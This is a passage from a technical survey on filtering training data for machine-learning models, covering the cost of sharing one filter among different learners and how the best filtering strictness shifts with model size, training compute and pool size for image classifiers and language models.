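In this example, both learners have the same B, so the fragile learner's bound is at least as high as the tolerant one's under every filter. A provider who minimizes the worst-case risk therefore picks the fragile learner's best filter, and sharing it raises the risk only for the tolerant learner. Averaged over the two learners, the increase is about 5% for t = 0.5 and 71% for t = 0.12.

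The outcome changes if the tolerant learner also needs more data, with B = 5 instead of 1 and t still 0.12. Its bound is then 0.050 with no filter and 0.122 with full removal, while the fragile learner's bound falls from 0.110 to 0.0245 as before. The larger of the two bounds is now smallest between these extremes, where the two curves cross. There the filter removes 63% of the data and leaves a contamination rate of 6.6%, and both bounds equal 0.082. This is 64% above the bound the tolerant learner would have with its own best filter, and more than three times the bound the fragile learner would have with its own.

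The compromise also has a higher average price of sharing, about 150%, compared with 72% if the provider removes all the bad data and accepts the tolerant learner's loss. A provider who wants to protect the worst-off learner can therefore need a different filter from one who wants the smallest average loss.

### What a larger dataset changes

With enough data, the contamination part of the bound dominates for every learner with A above zero. These learners then all do best with full removal, so they no longer need different filters. For the tolerant learner with A = 0.001 and B = 1, this happens at about 1.4 million data points if t = 0.5 and about 210 million if t = 0.12. This assumes the learner trains on all the data the filter keeps.

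Like the theorem on Huber estimators, this model gives only upper bounds on error, so the differences between these figures are not proven losses. Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat study a related problem, in which an imperfect judge selects training examples by their difficulty and correctness. They derive exact curves for the test error, which, unlike upper bounds, can show when less data is better. For LARP itself, the direct evidence on the loss from sharing a filter comes from experiments.

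### Tests on photographs and census records

Minchev and colleagues ran their main tests on two standard datasets. CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs in ten classes, such as cats and trucks, with 50,000 images for training. Adult contains census records, and the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They corrupted 30% of the training labels in each dataset at random and measured the learners' errors on separate, clean data.

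Their filter relies on neural networks' tendency to learn real patterns before they memorize wrong labels. For CIFAR-10, they trained a ResNet-9 network for only seven passes over the noisy data and recorded its loss on each image, a measure of how badly the network predicted the label. They then deleted the share p of images with the highest losses. For Adult, they did the same with a small two-layer network. At p = 25%, the filter caught more than 75% of the corrupted examples.

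This is an accurate filter in the terms of Theorem 4.6. Three quarters of the corrupted examples amount to 22.5% of the dataset, so at least 90% of what the filter removed was corrupted. The filter reduced the contamination rate from 30% to at most 10% and removed about 3.6% of the good data.

The CIFAR-10 learners were eight convolutional networks that differed only in L2 regularization, a penalty that keeps a network's weights small. A strong penalty makes it harder for the network to memorize wrong labels, but it can keep the network from learning the finer patterns in clean data. The Adult learners were of seven types, including random forests, a support vector machine and several methods that combine many simple decision rules.

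Filtering helped most of the learners considerably. Without it, the eight networks classified between 52% and 62.5% of the clean test images correctly. With a cutoff chosen for each network, accuracy rose to about 67%.

Sharing one cutoff raised the learners' risk by an average of about 1% to 3% in relative terms. For a network with an error rate of 33%, a 2.2% increase is about 0.7 percentage points, while filtering reduced the networks' error rates by 4.5 to 15 points. So even if a provider could offer only one filter, using it would be much better than publishing the noisy data.

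However, the losses may be uneven. An average increase in error of 2.2% over eight networks could in principle mean that one network's error rose by 17.6%, or almost 6 percentage points, while the error of the other seven did not change. The two-part bound gives some reason to expect such an imbalance, because in the simple example only the tolerant learner did worse.

Sharing one filter also did much less harm than the bound allows. With 30% bad data and t = 0.9, a filter that removes all the bad data discards a third of the dataset, which can raise the bound of a completely tolerant learner by 22%. None of the eight networks was close to completely tolerant, since each gained at least 4.5 points from filtering. The best amount of data to remove varied among the networks but was substantial for all of them.

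### What raised and lowered the price

The price rose with the number of learners that shared the filter. Minchev and colleagues measured this by averaging the price over all subsets of a given size from their set of learners. They call it the effect of heterogeneity, although the number of learners is distinct from how much they differ.

The price generally rose with the contamination rate ε, but in some tests with wrong labels it fell again when ε was high. The two-part bound can explain the rise, because at a fixed t the provider has to discard more good data to remove more bad data. It can't explain the fall if t stays fixed, but t may well increase with ε, since a filter that picks suspicious examples is more likely to remove a bad one when more of the data is bad. Minchev and colleagues leave the question open.

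Dataset size made little difference, and in many cases the penalty fell slightly as n grew. This is compatible with the theory's prediction that the conflict eventually disappears, because the tolerant learner's loss can fall slowly. In the example with t = 0.5, going from 25,000 to 50,000 points lowers it only from 10.1% to 9.4%. Datasets of this size are too small to show whether the penalty would vanish for a corpus of billions of documents.

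The clearest match with the theory came from a test with simulated filters. The experimenters knew which labels they had corrupted, so they could vary t directly. The loss from sharing one filter was smallest when t was either small or close to 1, and largest in between. If the filter is very poor, every learner does best when the provider removes almost nothing, and if it is nearly perfect, all of them can have clean data without giving up much volume. The best amount to remove differs most between learners when the filter is of middling quality.

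### Other kinds of bad data

Random wrong labels are an unusually simple form of contamination, so Minchev and colleagues repeated the experiment with other kinds. One test used CIFAR-10N, a version of the dataset labeled by paid annotators on Amazon Mechanical Turk. About 17% of these labels are wrong, and human mistakes are less evenly spread than random ones. The results were much like those with artificial noise.

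On Tiny ImageNet, which has 100,000 images in 200 classes, the effects were in the same direction but weaker. The suggested reason is that the task is harder, so all the networks do worse and the differences between cutoffs matter less.

In another group of tests, the labels were correct but the data contained shortcuts. For three of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, the experimenters added a 3 × 3-pixel patch to the corner of 85% of the images, in a colour that identified the class. A network can then recognise the patch instead of the object, and it fails on images without the patch. Networks learn such shortcuts quickly, so this filter removed the images with the lowest losses rather than the highest. At p = 25%, it removed more than 85% of the altered images.

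Each altered image is a real, correctly labeled photograph with nine pixels changed. A perfect filter would remove 85% of the images in each of the three affected classes, leaving only 750 of 5,000. Some learners can compensate by giving more weight to images from classes that have become rare, but others don't.

Minchev and colleagues varied the strength of this reweighting across ten networks. Networks with little reweighting did better when some shortcuts remained in the data, because having too few examples hurt them more than the patch did. Networks with strong reweighting did better with a stricter filter. In this test, the best amount of data to keep differs between networks even when the filter makes no mistakes, because the bad examples also contain useful information.

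### The same model with different goals

Whether a filter helps can also depend on how the learner is evaluated, even when the algorithm and data are the same. Minchev and colleagues tested this with a public dataset on bank account fraud, in which few cases are fraudulent and the groups defined by a sensitive attribute differ greatly in size. Their filter splits the data into four subsets by label and attribute, and removes a different proportion of each to reduce the imbalance.

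All seven users trained a random forest with 200 trees. Each user's risk was

|1 − MCC| + b × |1 − DI|

MCC, the Matthews correlation coefficient, measures how well the predictions match the true labels and equals 1 when they match perfectly. DI, the disparate impact rate, compares how often the model gives a particular outcome to each group and equals 1 when the rates are the same. The weight b ranged from 0, for a user who cares only about accuracy, to 2, for a user who cares strongly about equal treatment.

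The users can disagree about which filter is better. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one filter leads to a forest with an MCC of 0.5 and a DI of 0.6, and another to a forest with an MCC of 0.4 and a DI of 0.9. For the user with b = 0, the risks are 0.5 and 0.6, so the first filter is better. For the user with b = 2, the risks are 1.3 and 0.8, so the second is better. If both have to use the second filter, the first user's risk is 20% higher than it would be with the first.

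In the experiment, the loss from sharing again grew with the number of users and depended only weakly on dataset size. More data can't be relied on to remove this kind of conflict, because the users would still want different things from a model trained on unlimited data.

### How much of the measured price is chance

The comparison in these experiments favours per-model filters. In every run, Minchev and colleagues chose each learner's best cutoff using the same clean data on which they measured its error. Training a network involves chance, so its measured error varies a little between cutoffs even if the cutoff makes no real difference. Picking the lowest error therefore makes the per-model filter look better than it is. A shared cutoff benefits less, because the cutoff at which one network's error is low by chance is usually not the one at which the others' errors are.

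A simple calculation suggests how large this effect could be. Suppose ten cutoffs are equally good for every network, and each measured error has independent random noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points. The lowest of the ten measured errors for a single network is then, on average, 0.46 points below the true error. Averaging over eight networks reduces the noise, so the lowest of the ten mean errors is only 0.16 points below. At an error rate of 33%, this 0.30-point difference would make sharing one cutoff appear to raise the error by a relative 0.9%, although its true effect is zero.

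| Networks sharing the filter | Apparent price when the true price is zero |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 0.4% |
| 4 | 0.7% |
| 8 | 0.9% |

The apparent penalty grows with the number of networks, as the measured penalty did. Real differences between networks would produce a similar curve, so we can't tell from the rise alone how much of the measured penalty is real. The assumed variation of 0.3 points is only illustrative, and chance effects that affect all networks equally would cancel out.

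A significance test doesn't solve the problem either. The per-model cutoff is chosen as the best one in each run, so the measured penalty for sharing one cutoff can never be negative. The average penalty over several runs will be above zero even if the same cutoff is really best for every learner, and more runs will only make that result look more certain.

A further test gives better evidence that part of the disadvantage of sharing one filter is real. Minchev and colleagues trained 25 networks with evenly spaced levels of regularization and formed groups from them. When they kept the number of networks in a group fixed and spaced them further apart, the disadvantage grew. Chance alone would not cause this, because its effect doesn't depend on how different the networks are. Adding networks at a fixed spacing had a larger effect, but this both widened the range of regularization and increased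 the possible effect of chance.

A cleaner measurement would use one set of training runs to choose the cutoffs and a new set, with different test images, to measure the errors. Per-model filters could then do worse than the shared one in some runs, and the average difference in error would measure how much they help.

Two other features of the experiments make the price look too low. First, the per-model filters in most tests used the same scores and differed only in the cutoff. A filter designed for one learner could also score the data differently, and might do better than any cutoff on the shared scores. Second, the shared cutoff was the one with the smallest average price, whereas LARP aims to minimize the worst-case risk. The example with B = 5 showed that LARP's aim can lead to a considerably higher price. These two effects work against the effect of chance, and the experiments don't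 show which is larger.

### When sharing pays for itself

Even a real price may be worth paying if filtering is expensive. Minchev and colleagues compare the two in a game in which each of k learners can either pay for its own filter or split the cost of a shared one. The shared filter saves k − 1 rounds of filtering, and the learners together lose k times the average price P. If the saving exceeds the loss, one can divide the cost so that nobody would do better alone:

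k × P < (k − 1) × (cost of filtering once)

For eight learners, sharing a filter is worthwhile only if the average loss from sharing is below 7/8 of the cost of one round. The fair division charges less to the learners that lose most from sharing, and they could even receive a payment if their loss exceeds the cost of their own filter.

The comparison requires a common unit for accuracy and money, which the theorem doesn't provide. If half a percentage point of error matters a great deal to someone, a shared filter may not be worth the savings. Minchev and colleagues prove that sharing a filter is worthwhile for large enough datasets if the loss in utility is bounded, since the cost of filtering keeps growing with the size of the dataset. But a larger dataset may also support a more valuable model, and the same relative increase in error would then cost the model's owner more.

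### From small classifiers to language models

The networks in the main CIFAR-10 test have about 240,000 parameters each, roughly 1/29,000 as many as a 7-billion-parameter language model. They are also all the same size, so these tests don't show whether a small model and a large one can share a filter. Every learner trained on all the data the filter kept, with no fixed limit on computation. Under such a limit, some might not have been able to use all of it.

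Web filters are also unlikely to be as selective as the CIFAR-10 filter. At p = 25%, at least 90% of what that filter removed was bad. The classifier step in DCLM-Baseline keeps the top tenth of the documents that reach it. Even if half of those documents were bad and the classifier removed all of them, 44% of what it removed would be good. The two-part bound suggests that a tolerant learner could lose much more from such a filter than the networks lost in these experiments, if it had enough computing power to use the discarded text.

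Bad text is also harder to define than a wrong label. Minchev and colleagues point out that one document can contain both useful and noisy tokens, and that a provider might prefer to edit it rather than delete it, which LARP's definition doesn't allow. A cat photo labeled "truck" teaches a classifier something false, whereas a badly written page about cats still consists mostly of real words in a plausible order, so A may be much smaller for a language model on ordinary web text than for these classifiers on wrong labels.

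## Small and large models on unfiltered web text

LARP's two-part bound treats each learner's sensitivity to bad data as a fixed number, but a language model's sensitivity depends on its size and how long it trains. In experiments that Mohri and colleagues published in May 2026, a very small model did better when trained on most filtered versions of a web sample than on the raw sample, however long it trained. Models about twenty times larger eventually did better when trained on the raw sample.

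### One sample, five filters

Training dozens of models on all 240 trillion tokens of the DataComp-LM pool would be too expensive, so Mohri and colleagues applied each of five filters to their random sample of 670 million tokens.

| Training set | Tokens left |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered pool | 670 million |
| Common-word rule | 338 million |
| Repetition rule | 304 million |
| English rule | 189 million |
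| RefinedWeb | 87 million |
| DCLM-Baseline | 14 million |

With so little text, even a modest computing budget pays for many passes over the data, which is the situation that developers will face if computing power keeps growing faster than the web. Mohri and colleagues trained models of between 15 million and 7 billion parameters over the whole study, and repeated the runs with different amounts of training. They wanted the best result that a dataset D allows at any cost:

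L*(D) = the lowest loss over all model sizes M and training lengths N

The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. It was measured on three collections of English text: C4 (filtered web text), FineWeb-Edu (educational web pages) and Cosmopedia (machine-written texts). All three are much cleaner than a raw crawl, so if the choice of test favours any training sets, it should favour the filtered ones.

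The 15-million-parameter model trained on up to 100 billion tokens, or about 150 passes over the pool. Its loss was still falling, but the raw pool showed no sign of catching up with four of the five filtered sets. The exception was DCLM-Baseline, which had 14 million tokens. From 330 million parameters upward, the pool beat all five filtered sets after enough training, and it did so earlier for larger models. The lowest loss in this comparison was 3.37, from a 1-billion-parameter model trained on the pool.

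As training compute increases, the raw pool goes from the worst of the six training sets to the best. At every compute level, at least two other training sets gave a lower loss than the repetition rule did, so a provider who chose that rule as a compromise would not have picked the best set for anyone.

Mohri and colleagues also tested DCLM-Baseline with 100 million tokens, in case it had lost only because 14 million is too few for any model. Obtaining that many would normally require a raw sample seven times larger. The pool and the looser filters still outperformed it with large enough models and enough training. Scores on three question-answering benchmarks were noisier but showed roughly the same trends.

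The English rule removes 72% of the tokens, mostly text in other languages. Although all the tests are in English, the larger models predicted English better when those tokens stayed in.

### Random strings and shuffled words

To find out what happens with text that is certainly bad, Mohri and colleagues made their own and added it to the pool.

For one kind, they invented 10,000 "words" of three to eight random letters and strung them together into random documents. For the other, they took new web documents and shuffled the words in each, which destroys the grammar but keeps the vocabulary. A shuffled sentence about the capital of France still has "France" and "Paris" close together. At most, they added eight times as much shuffled text as real text, which left about a tenth of the documents intact.

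The smallest model did worse with any amount of shuffled words or random strings. At 330 million parameters, every shuffled mixture except the largest gave a lower loss than the pool alone after about 11 billion tokens of training. The largest mixture was still improving when training ended at 100 billion tokens. Random strings hurt small models less than shuffled words did, perhaps because they are easier to tell apart from real text, but there is also less to learn from them. Adding 20% random text even helped slightly. Mohri and colleagues suggest that it may have acted as regularization, or that strings of word-like length separated by spaces slightly resemble language.

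The same documents can therefore harm one learner and help another.

### Room for the bad data

Mohri and colleagues explain the effect of size with a very simple learner, a linear predictor that has to handle several tasks at once. The inputs of each task have nothing in common with those of the others, so in principle one can always tell which task an input belongs to. The predictor's rank r is the number of separate input–output patterns it can store. Their Proposition 7.1 gives the smallest squared error it can reach:

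error = noise + σ²ᵣ₊₁ + σ²ᵣ₊₂ + … + σ²ᵨ

The training data contains ρ patterns, ordered from strongest to weakest, and each σ² is the strength of one pattern. The predictor stores the r strongest patterns and misses the rest. If r is at least ρ, only the noise remains.

Suppose 90% of the data is junk and 10% is good, and each part contains one pattern. The two patterns differ in strength only because of how often they occur, and their outputs are unrelated. The two values of σ² are then 0.9 and 0.1. A rank-1 predictor stores the junk pattern because that reduces its total error most, so it does no better on good inputs than if it had learned nothing. Filtering out the junk would fix this completely. A rank-2 predictor stores both patterns and gains nothing from the filter.

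The proposition applies to unlimited data, so it can show that bad data doesn't harm a large enough predictor, but not that bad data helps. The measured gains presumably arise because real text is scarce, and a model trained many times on the same 670 million tokens can still learn something from a new page, even a shuffled one.

It also assumes that the learner can tell good inputs from bad, which a language model can't do at the start of a document. When Mohri and colleagues added twice as much shuffled text as real text, two thirds of the training documents began with a randomly chosen word. The 330-million-parameter model still had a lower average loss over whole documents than one trained on the pool alone, but it lost this advantage on the first token, where there is no earlier text to show whether the document is shuffled. Mohri and colleagues don't expect larger models to avoid this.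 It matters little in practice because people rarely use a language model to guess the first word of a page.

### Wrong answers

Extra capacity doesn't help if the bad text states something false but otherwise looks exactly like the good text. A model trained often enough on the claim that the capital of France is Copenhagen will learn it. For this case, Mohri and colleagues use a different idealization, in which the probability a well-trained model gives to an answer is the share of similar training examples that contain it, weighted by similarity.

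Let q be the share of relevant text that gives the right answer. A filter keeps a fraction r of the right text and a fraction w of the wrong text. The reduction in loss from using the filter is then

gain = −ln(q + (1 − q) × w/r)

The filter helps only if it keeps a smaller share of wrong answers (w) than of right ones (r). If 900 of 1,000 relevant passages are right, a filter that keeps 40% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones leaves 360 and 20, so the share of right answers rises from 90% to 94.7%. The loss falls by ln(0.947/0.9), or 0.05 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms). If the filter instead keeps 20% of the right passages and 40% of the wrong ones, it leaves 180 and 40, so the share falls to 81.8% and the loss rises by 0.10 nats.

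| Share of relevant text that is right | Wrong text all removed | Wrong text kept half as often as right | Wrong text kept twice as often as right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | +0.69 | +0.29 | −0.41 |
| 90% | +0.11 | +0.05 | −0.10 |
| 99% | +0.01 | +0.005 | −0.01 |

A quality classifier could plausibly fall into the last column on some topics, since it may accept a well-written page of medical nonsense and reject a curt but correct forum reply.

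The formula doesn't depend on how much text the filter removes. Removing 99% of both the right and the wrong passages doesn't change its result, as long as some relevant passages remain. If a strict filter happens to remove nearly all the right ones, r approaches zero and the loss can become very large. The formula therefore isolates the effect of false statements, but it is a poor guide to how much text a model needs.

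To see how common such statements are, Mohri and colleagues searched Common Crawl for documents that matched rare keywords from exam questions, and had GPT-5 mini judge whether each document supported or contradicted the correct answer. Most did neither, and the last column below excludes them.

| Subject | Supporting documents (average) | Contradicting documents (average) | Share supporting |
|---|---|---|---|
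| World religions | 5.89 | 0.00 | 100% |
| Astronomy | 2.03 | 0.14 | 94% |
| College biology | 2.67 | 0.17 | 94% |
| Medical genetics | 2.80 | 0.23 | 92% |

With shares this high, even a perfect filter for false statements would gain less than 0.1 nats on such questions. But these are textbook facts that few people have a reason to dispute. The shares could be quite different for diet, politics and investment advice, or for a topic on which someone has planted text.

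The two idealizations have opposite implications for sharing one filter across models. If the bad text is recognisable junk, small models need a filter but large ones don't. If it consists of false statements in ordinary prose, a filter that removes them helps models of every size. The wrong labels in LARP's image experiments were like these false statements, which may be one reason a single cutoff suited those networks so well.

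### The crossing point moves with the pool

A sample of 670 million tokens is less than 1/300,000 of the full pool. Mohri and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with larger samples, using only RefinedWeb as the filter, and recorded how much training a model needs before it does better on the raw pool than it ever can on RefinedWeb. For models with 1 billion parameters, the crossing points were roughly as follows. The last column uses the standard estimate of six floating-point operations (FLOPs) per parameter and token.

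| Pool | Passes needed | Tokens processed | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 670 million tokens | 1 | 0.7 billion | 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs |
| 2 billion tokens | 3 | 6 billion | 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs |
| 10 billion tokens | 10 | 100 billion | 6 × 10²⁰ FLOPs |

When the pool is 15 times larger, the raw pool needs about 150 times as much training to overtake the filtered one. For a model with 80 million parameters, the raw pool overtook the filtered one at a pool size of 670 million tokens but not at 10 billion. With too many passes over the data, the loss starts to rise again, and the raw pool may then never overtake the filtered one. Larger models need far fewer passes to reach that point.

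Mohri and colleagues projected these results to 240 trillion tokens under two alternative assumptions about how future developers will train. One is that the model processes 600 tokens per parameter, and the other is that it makes four passes over the pool. Under either assumption, the raw pool would beat RefinedWeb at about 10³⁰ FLOPs.

The agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because the two versions describe very different models. At 10³⁰ FLOPs, 600 tokens per parameter implies a model of about 17 trillion parameters trained on about 42 passes through the pool, while four passes implies a model of about 170 trillion parameters. The projection also extends to a pool 24,000 times the size of the largest one tested. Because it is a power law, an error of 0.1 in the exponent would change the answer by a factor of 2.7. Some of the crossing points it is based on are also extrapolated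 from runs that ended too early.

Real pools also contain more repeated text than small random samples do, as Mohri and colleagues acknowledge. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (Fang, Pouransari and colleagues, 2025) found that 33% of the documents in one version of DCLM-Baseline had near-duplicates, compared with 83% in a version built from 20 times as much of the crawl. The full pool therefore contains much less distinct text than its token count suggests.

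xAI's Grok 4 is the largest training run known to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOPs. The projected crossing point is 2,000 times higher. Epoch AI estimates that frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, it would reach the crossing point a little under five years after Grok 4.

Single runs may not keep growing like that, though. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOPs to train, according to Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, cited in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report. In the same report, Anthropic's chief scientist Jared Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without ever exceeding that amount in one run, because algorithms have improved so quickly. Better algorithms might also lower the crossing point, since Mohri and colleagues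 measured it with one conventional type of model and training method. They didn't test synthetic training data or mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token.

For now, filtering the full pool still pays, and Mohri and colleagues expect it to remain important wherever compute is the bottleneck.

### Ten passes over strict data

Fang and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. They compared DCLM-Baseline with RefinedWeb, which is about ten times larger, and kept the total amount of training the same. At several training budgets, ten passes over the strictly filtered DCLM-Baseline gave better benchmark scores than one pass over RefinedWeb.

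The result depended on weight decay, which works much like the L2 regularization in LARP's image tests. The scores below are averages on the same core benchmarks that Li and colleagues used, for models with 12.6 billion parameters trained on 252 billion tokens.

| Passes over DCLM-Baseline | Distinct tokens | Score, usual weight decay | Score, doubled weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 252 billion | 55.0 | 54.7 |
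| 2 | 126 billion | 54.1 | 54.6 |
| 5 | 50 billion | 53.2 | 53.9 |
| 10 | 25 billion | 48.9 | 52.3 |

Repetition does some harm in every case, but doubling the weight decay undoes more than half of it at ten passes. Mohri and colleagues also tuned weight decay, so untuned weight decay doesn't explain why their strict filters did worse.

A more important difference is that Fang and colleagues let the model see the looser data only once. Their budget allowed one pass over RefinedWeb, so they were comparing new text of lower quality with more repetition of better text. Mohri and colleagues allowed any number of passes over either set, and with repeated passes a model has more left to learn from the looser set.

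The number of distinct tokens per parameter also differed greatly. Fang and colleagues' model had two at ten passes. In the 670-million-token experiment, a 1-billion-parameter model had 0.09 on RefinedWeb and 0.014 on DCLM-Baseline. Fang and colleagues found that strictly filtered data loses its advantage when it has too few distinct tokens for the model's size. They expect that if data becomes much scarcer than compute, a few passes over RefinedWeb will probably beat many passes over DCLM-Baseline.

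They also did not test the raw pool. Their looser option, RefinedWeb, already excludes 87% of the crawl's tokens, so it is fairly strictly filtered by the other study's standards. The findings are therefore compatible. A developer with enough compute to process the looser set about once should filter strictly and repeat the data, and one with enough compute to exhaust the strict set should loosen the filter.

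### Who loses from a shared filter

A large model that has to share a strict filter with a small one gets less text than it could use. It can train on that text repeatedly, but repetition works less well the larger the model is. In *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026), which studies a scarce dataset mixed into other text, the best number of repetitions reached 15 to 20 but fell as models grew, because larger models memorize the data more easily. Wang and Kanamori (2026), in *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, also found that the best count changes with model size. For a model with 520 million parameters, cutting the repetitions of a mathematical text collection from sixteen to eight improved the loss and shortened training.

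If the provider shares the raw pool instead, the small model does worse, and more training doesn't help it. In LARP's terms, the small model is the fragile learner, while the large one is tolerant and needs more data. If risk is measured by loss, LARP's rule of minimizing the worst-case risk would serve only the small model. A small language model nearly always has a higher loss than a large one, whatever the two train on, so the worst-case risk is the small model's risk. The rule therefore selects the filter that is best for the small model, regardless of how it affects the large one. A provider who cares about both would have to minimize the price of sharing, which measures each model's loss relative to what it could achieve with its own filter.

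Nobody has measured that penalty for models of different sizes. For corpora drawn from the whole web, the choice today is between stricter and looser filters, because no known training run comes near the point where unfiltered data would work better. With smaller pools, such as 10 billion raw tokens from a less common language or a specialist archive, small and large models could already need different filtering. If such a corpus behaved like the Common Crawl sample of that size, a 1-billion-parameter model would do better without RefinedWeb's rules after about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, roughly a millionth of the compute used to train Grok 4. An 80-million-parameter model would do better with the rules however long it trained.

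## How strict a filter each training budget favours

The same model can need a different filter if it trains for much longer. A provider who filters once may serve runs whose training budgets, the computation spent on each, differ by a factor of a thousand. The idea that the filter should depend on the budget goes back to *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (Goyal, Maini and colleagues, 2024), which tested it on models that match images with captions.

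### Good data wears out

Goyal and colleagues trained CLIP models, which learn to match captions to images, on a pool of 128 million image–caption pairs from the web. They kept model size fixed and varied only the length of training, from 32 million to 640 million samples seen. One of their filters followed the recipe of LAION, a public image dataset. It keeps pairs whose image and caption match closely, about 10% of the pool.

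After 128 million training samples, average accuracy on 18 image tasks was 7.5 percentage points higher with the filtered data than with the raw pool. Beyond about 450 million samples, the raw pool was better. By then the model had seen each filtered pair about 35 times, but each raw pair only three or four times. Longer training also favoured a looser cutoff on the matching score. At 32 million samples, keeping the top 10–20% worked best and keeping the top 40% worked worst. At 640 million, the order was reversed.

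Their explanation is that a model learns less from a sample each time it sees it again. They describe the error after n samples as a × n^b + d, where b is negative and a more negative b means more useful data. When the model sees a sample for the (k + 1)th time, b has shrunk to

b × (1/2)^(k/τ)

where τ is the number of repetitions that halves the data's usefulness. Suppose τ is 4 and some weaker data starts out 60% as useful as the good data. The good data keeps 84% of its usefulness on the second viewing and 59% on the fourth, so by then an unseen weaker sample teaches slightly more. A run that is long enough to reach this point should admit the weaker data, and a shorter one shouldn't.

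Language models may reach that turning point less often. Goyal and colleagues note that CLIP models commonly train for 30 to 40 passes over their data, while language models rarely train for more than three or four. They also expect the turning point to come later in larger pools, because CLIP learns by comparing samples and the number of possible comparisons grows with the square of the pool's size. Mohri and colleagues have since found a similar reversal in language models trained for many passes over a small pool. But most language models are trained on far more text, so it matters whether the best cutoff also depends on the budget when no data is repeated.

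### Looser filters without repetition

Mizrahi, Larsen and colleagues found in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) that the best cutoff depends on the training budget. They trained more than 500 language models, with 50 million to 6.6 billion parameters, on 1.1 to 152 billion tokens. Their filter, BETR, scores documents by how closely they resemble practice questions from standard benchmarks. To find the best cutoff, they kept the top 3%, 10%, 30% or 100% of a pool's tokens and fitted curves to the models' average accuracy on ten benchmarks.

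One of their pools was Nemotron-CC, which has 6.3 trillion tokens, including 1.9 trillion that a language model produced by rephrasing web pages. The top 3% worked best for budgets below 10²¹ FLOPs, the top 10% at around 10²², and the top 30% beyond 10²³. Even the top 3% of this pool contains about 190 billion tokens, more than any run behind the curves used. No run needed to repeat data, so repetition can't explain the shift. Mizrahi and colleagues suggest that small models need more selective data, while larger ones can learn from noisier but more varied text. Mohri and colleagues' experiments with shuffled words also support this.

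The other pool was DCLM-RefinedWeb, the 24 trillion tokens that remain of Common Crawl after rules like RefinedWeb's. If C is the training compute in FLOPs, the best percentage of tokens to keep is roughly

- 4 × 10⁻⁵ × C^0.25 on Nemotron-CC
- 6 × 10⁻³ × C^0.14 on DCLM-RefinedWeb

For a budget of 10²⁰ FLOPs, C^0.14 is about 631, and multiplying by 0.006 gives 3.8%. For 10²³ FLOPs, C^0.14 is about 1,660, which gives 10%.

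| Training compute | Best share of Nemotron-CC | Best share of DCLM-RefinedWeb | Tokens kept from DCLM-RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ FLOPs | 4.0% | 3.8% | 0.9 trillion |
| 10²¹ FLOPs | 7.1% | 5.2% | 1.3 trillion |
| 10²² FLOPs | 12.6% | 7.2% | 1.7 trillion |
| 10²³ FLOPs | 22.5% | 10.0% | 2.4 trillion |

A thousandfold increase in budget thus multiplies the best share by 5.6 on one pool and by 2.6 on the other.

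These formulas are based on only four cutoffs. The strictest was 3%, so the smallest models might have done better with 1%. The largest run behind the curves used about 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs, so the last row of the table is an extrapolation. Extrapolating further soon gives conflicting results for different pools. On Nemotron-CC, the best share reaches 100% at about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, less than a tenth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. On DCLM-RefinedWeb, a run as large as Grok 4's should still discard two thirds of the pool. Mizrahi and colleagues acknowledge that a different type of curve might fit better at extreme scales.

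### Model size or length of training

The runs behind these formulas are compute-optimal, meaning they divide compute between model size and training length to minimize loss. A larger budget therefore increases both the model size and the number of tokens. Mizrahi and colleagues also examined increasing only the number of tokens. For a model with 6.6 billion parameters on Nemotron-CC, the best share grew as D^0.13, where D is the number of training tokens, so ten times as many tokens raise the best share by only about 35%.

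This gives an estimate of the effect of model size. In compute-optimal runs, parameters and tokens both grow roughly as the square root of compute. If the effects of size and length simply multiply, the compute exponent is the average of the size and length exponents. A compute exponent of 0.25 and a length exponent of 0.13 then imply a size exponent of 0.37. The best share for a model ten times larger would be about 2.3 times as large.

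This is a rough estimate from two fitted curves, but it implies that a provider can't choose a cutoff from the training budget alone. Developers often train small models on far more tokens than is compute-optimal, because small models are cheaper to run afterwards. If one model has a tenth of another's parameters and trains on ten times as many tokens, the two take the same compute to train, but the best cutoff for the larger model would still keep about 1.7 times as much of the pool.

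### A null result at smaller budgets

Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, looked for the same trend but saw no clear relationship between compute and the best filter cutoff once they allowed for noise in the benchmark scores. They applied ordinary quality classifiers to RedPajama-V2, a web dataset of 32 trillion tokens, and varied the cutoff, the model size and the length of training. They suspect that the other team's reliance on extrapolation explains why the two results differ.

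The range of budgets may also explain much of the disagreement. The largest run that Nait Saada and colleagues list is a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on 120 billion tokens, or about 9 × 10²⁰ FLOPs. Below 10²¹ FLOPs, Mizrahi and colleagues also found that the same cutoff, the top 3%, was the best of their four at every budget. The two results therefore conflict less than they seem to. The evidence for looser filters comes from larger runs, which only Mizrahi and colleagues trained, and from curves that extend beyond those runs.

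### Filters that change places

A provider can easily rank filters from strict to loose when they are cutoffs on one score, but many filters differ in kind and are harder to rank. Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*, built QualityPajama, a suite of 23 datasets from Common Crawl. They filtered the text in 14 of them, for example by removing offensive pages, near-duplicates or pages that few others link to. The other nine contain text rewritten by a language model, in some cases mixed with ordinary web text.

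They trained over 2,000 models and fitted a formula for the loss to each dataset:

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, and E the loss that would remain with unlimited model size and data. Filtering changed all five fitted numbers, often improving one while worsening another. Datasets with a larger exponent, which makes the loss fall faster, also tended to have a larger coefficient, which makes it start higher.

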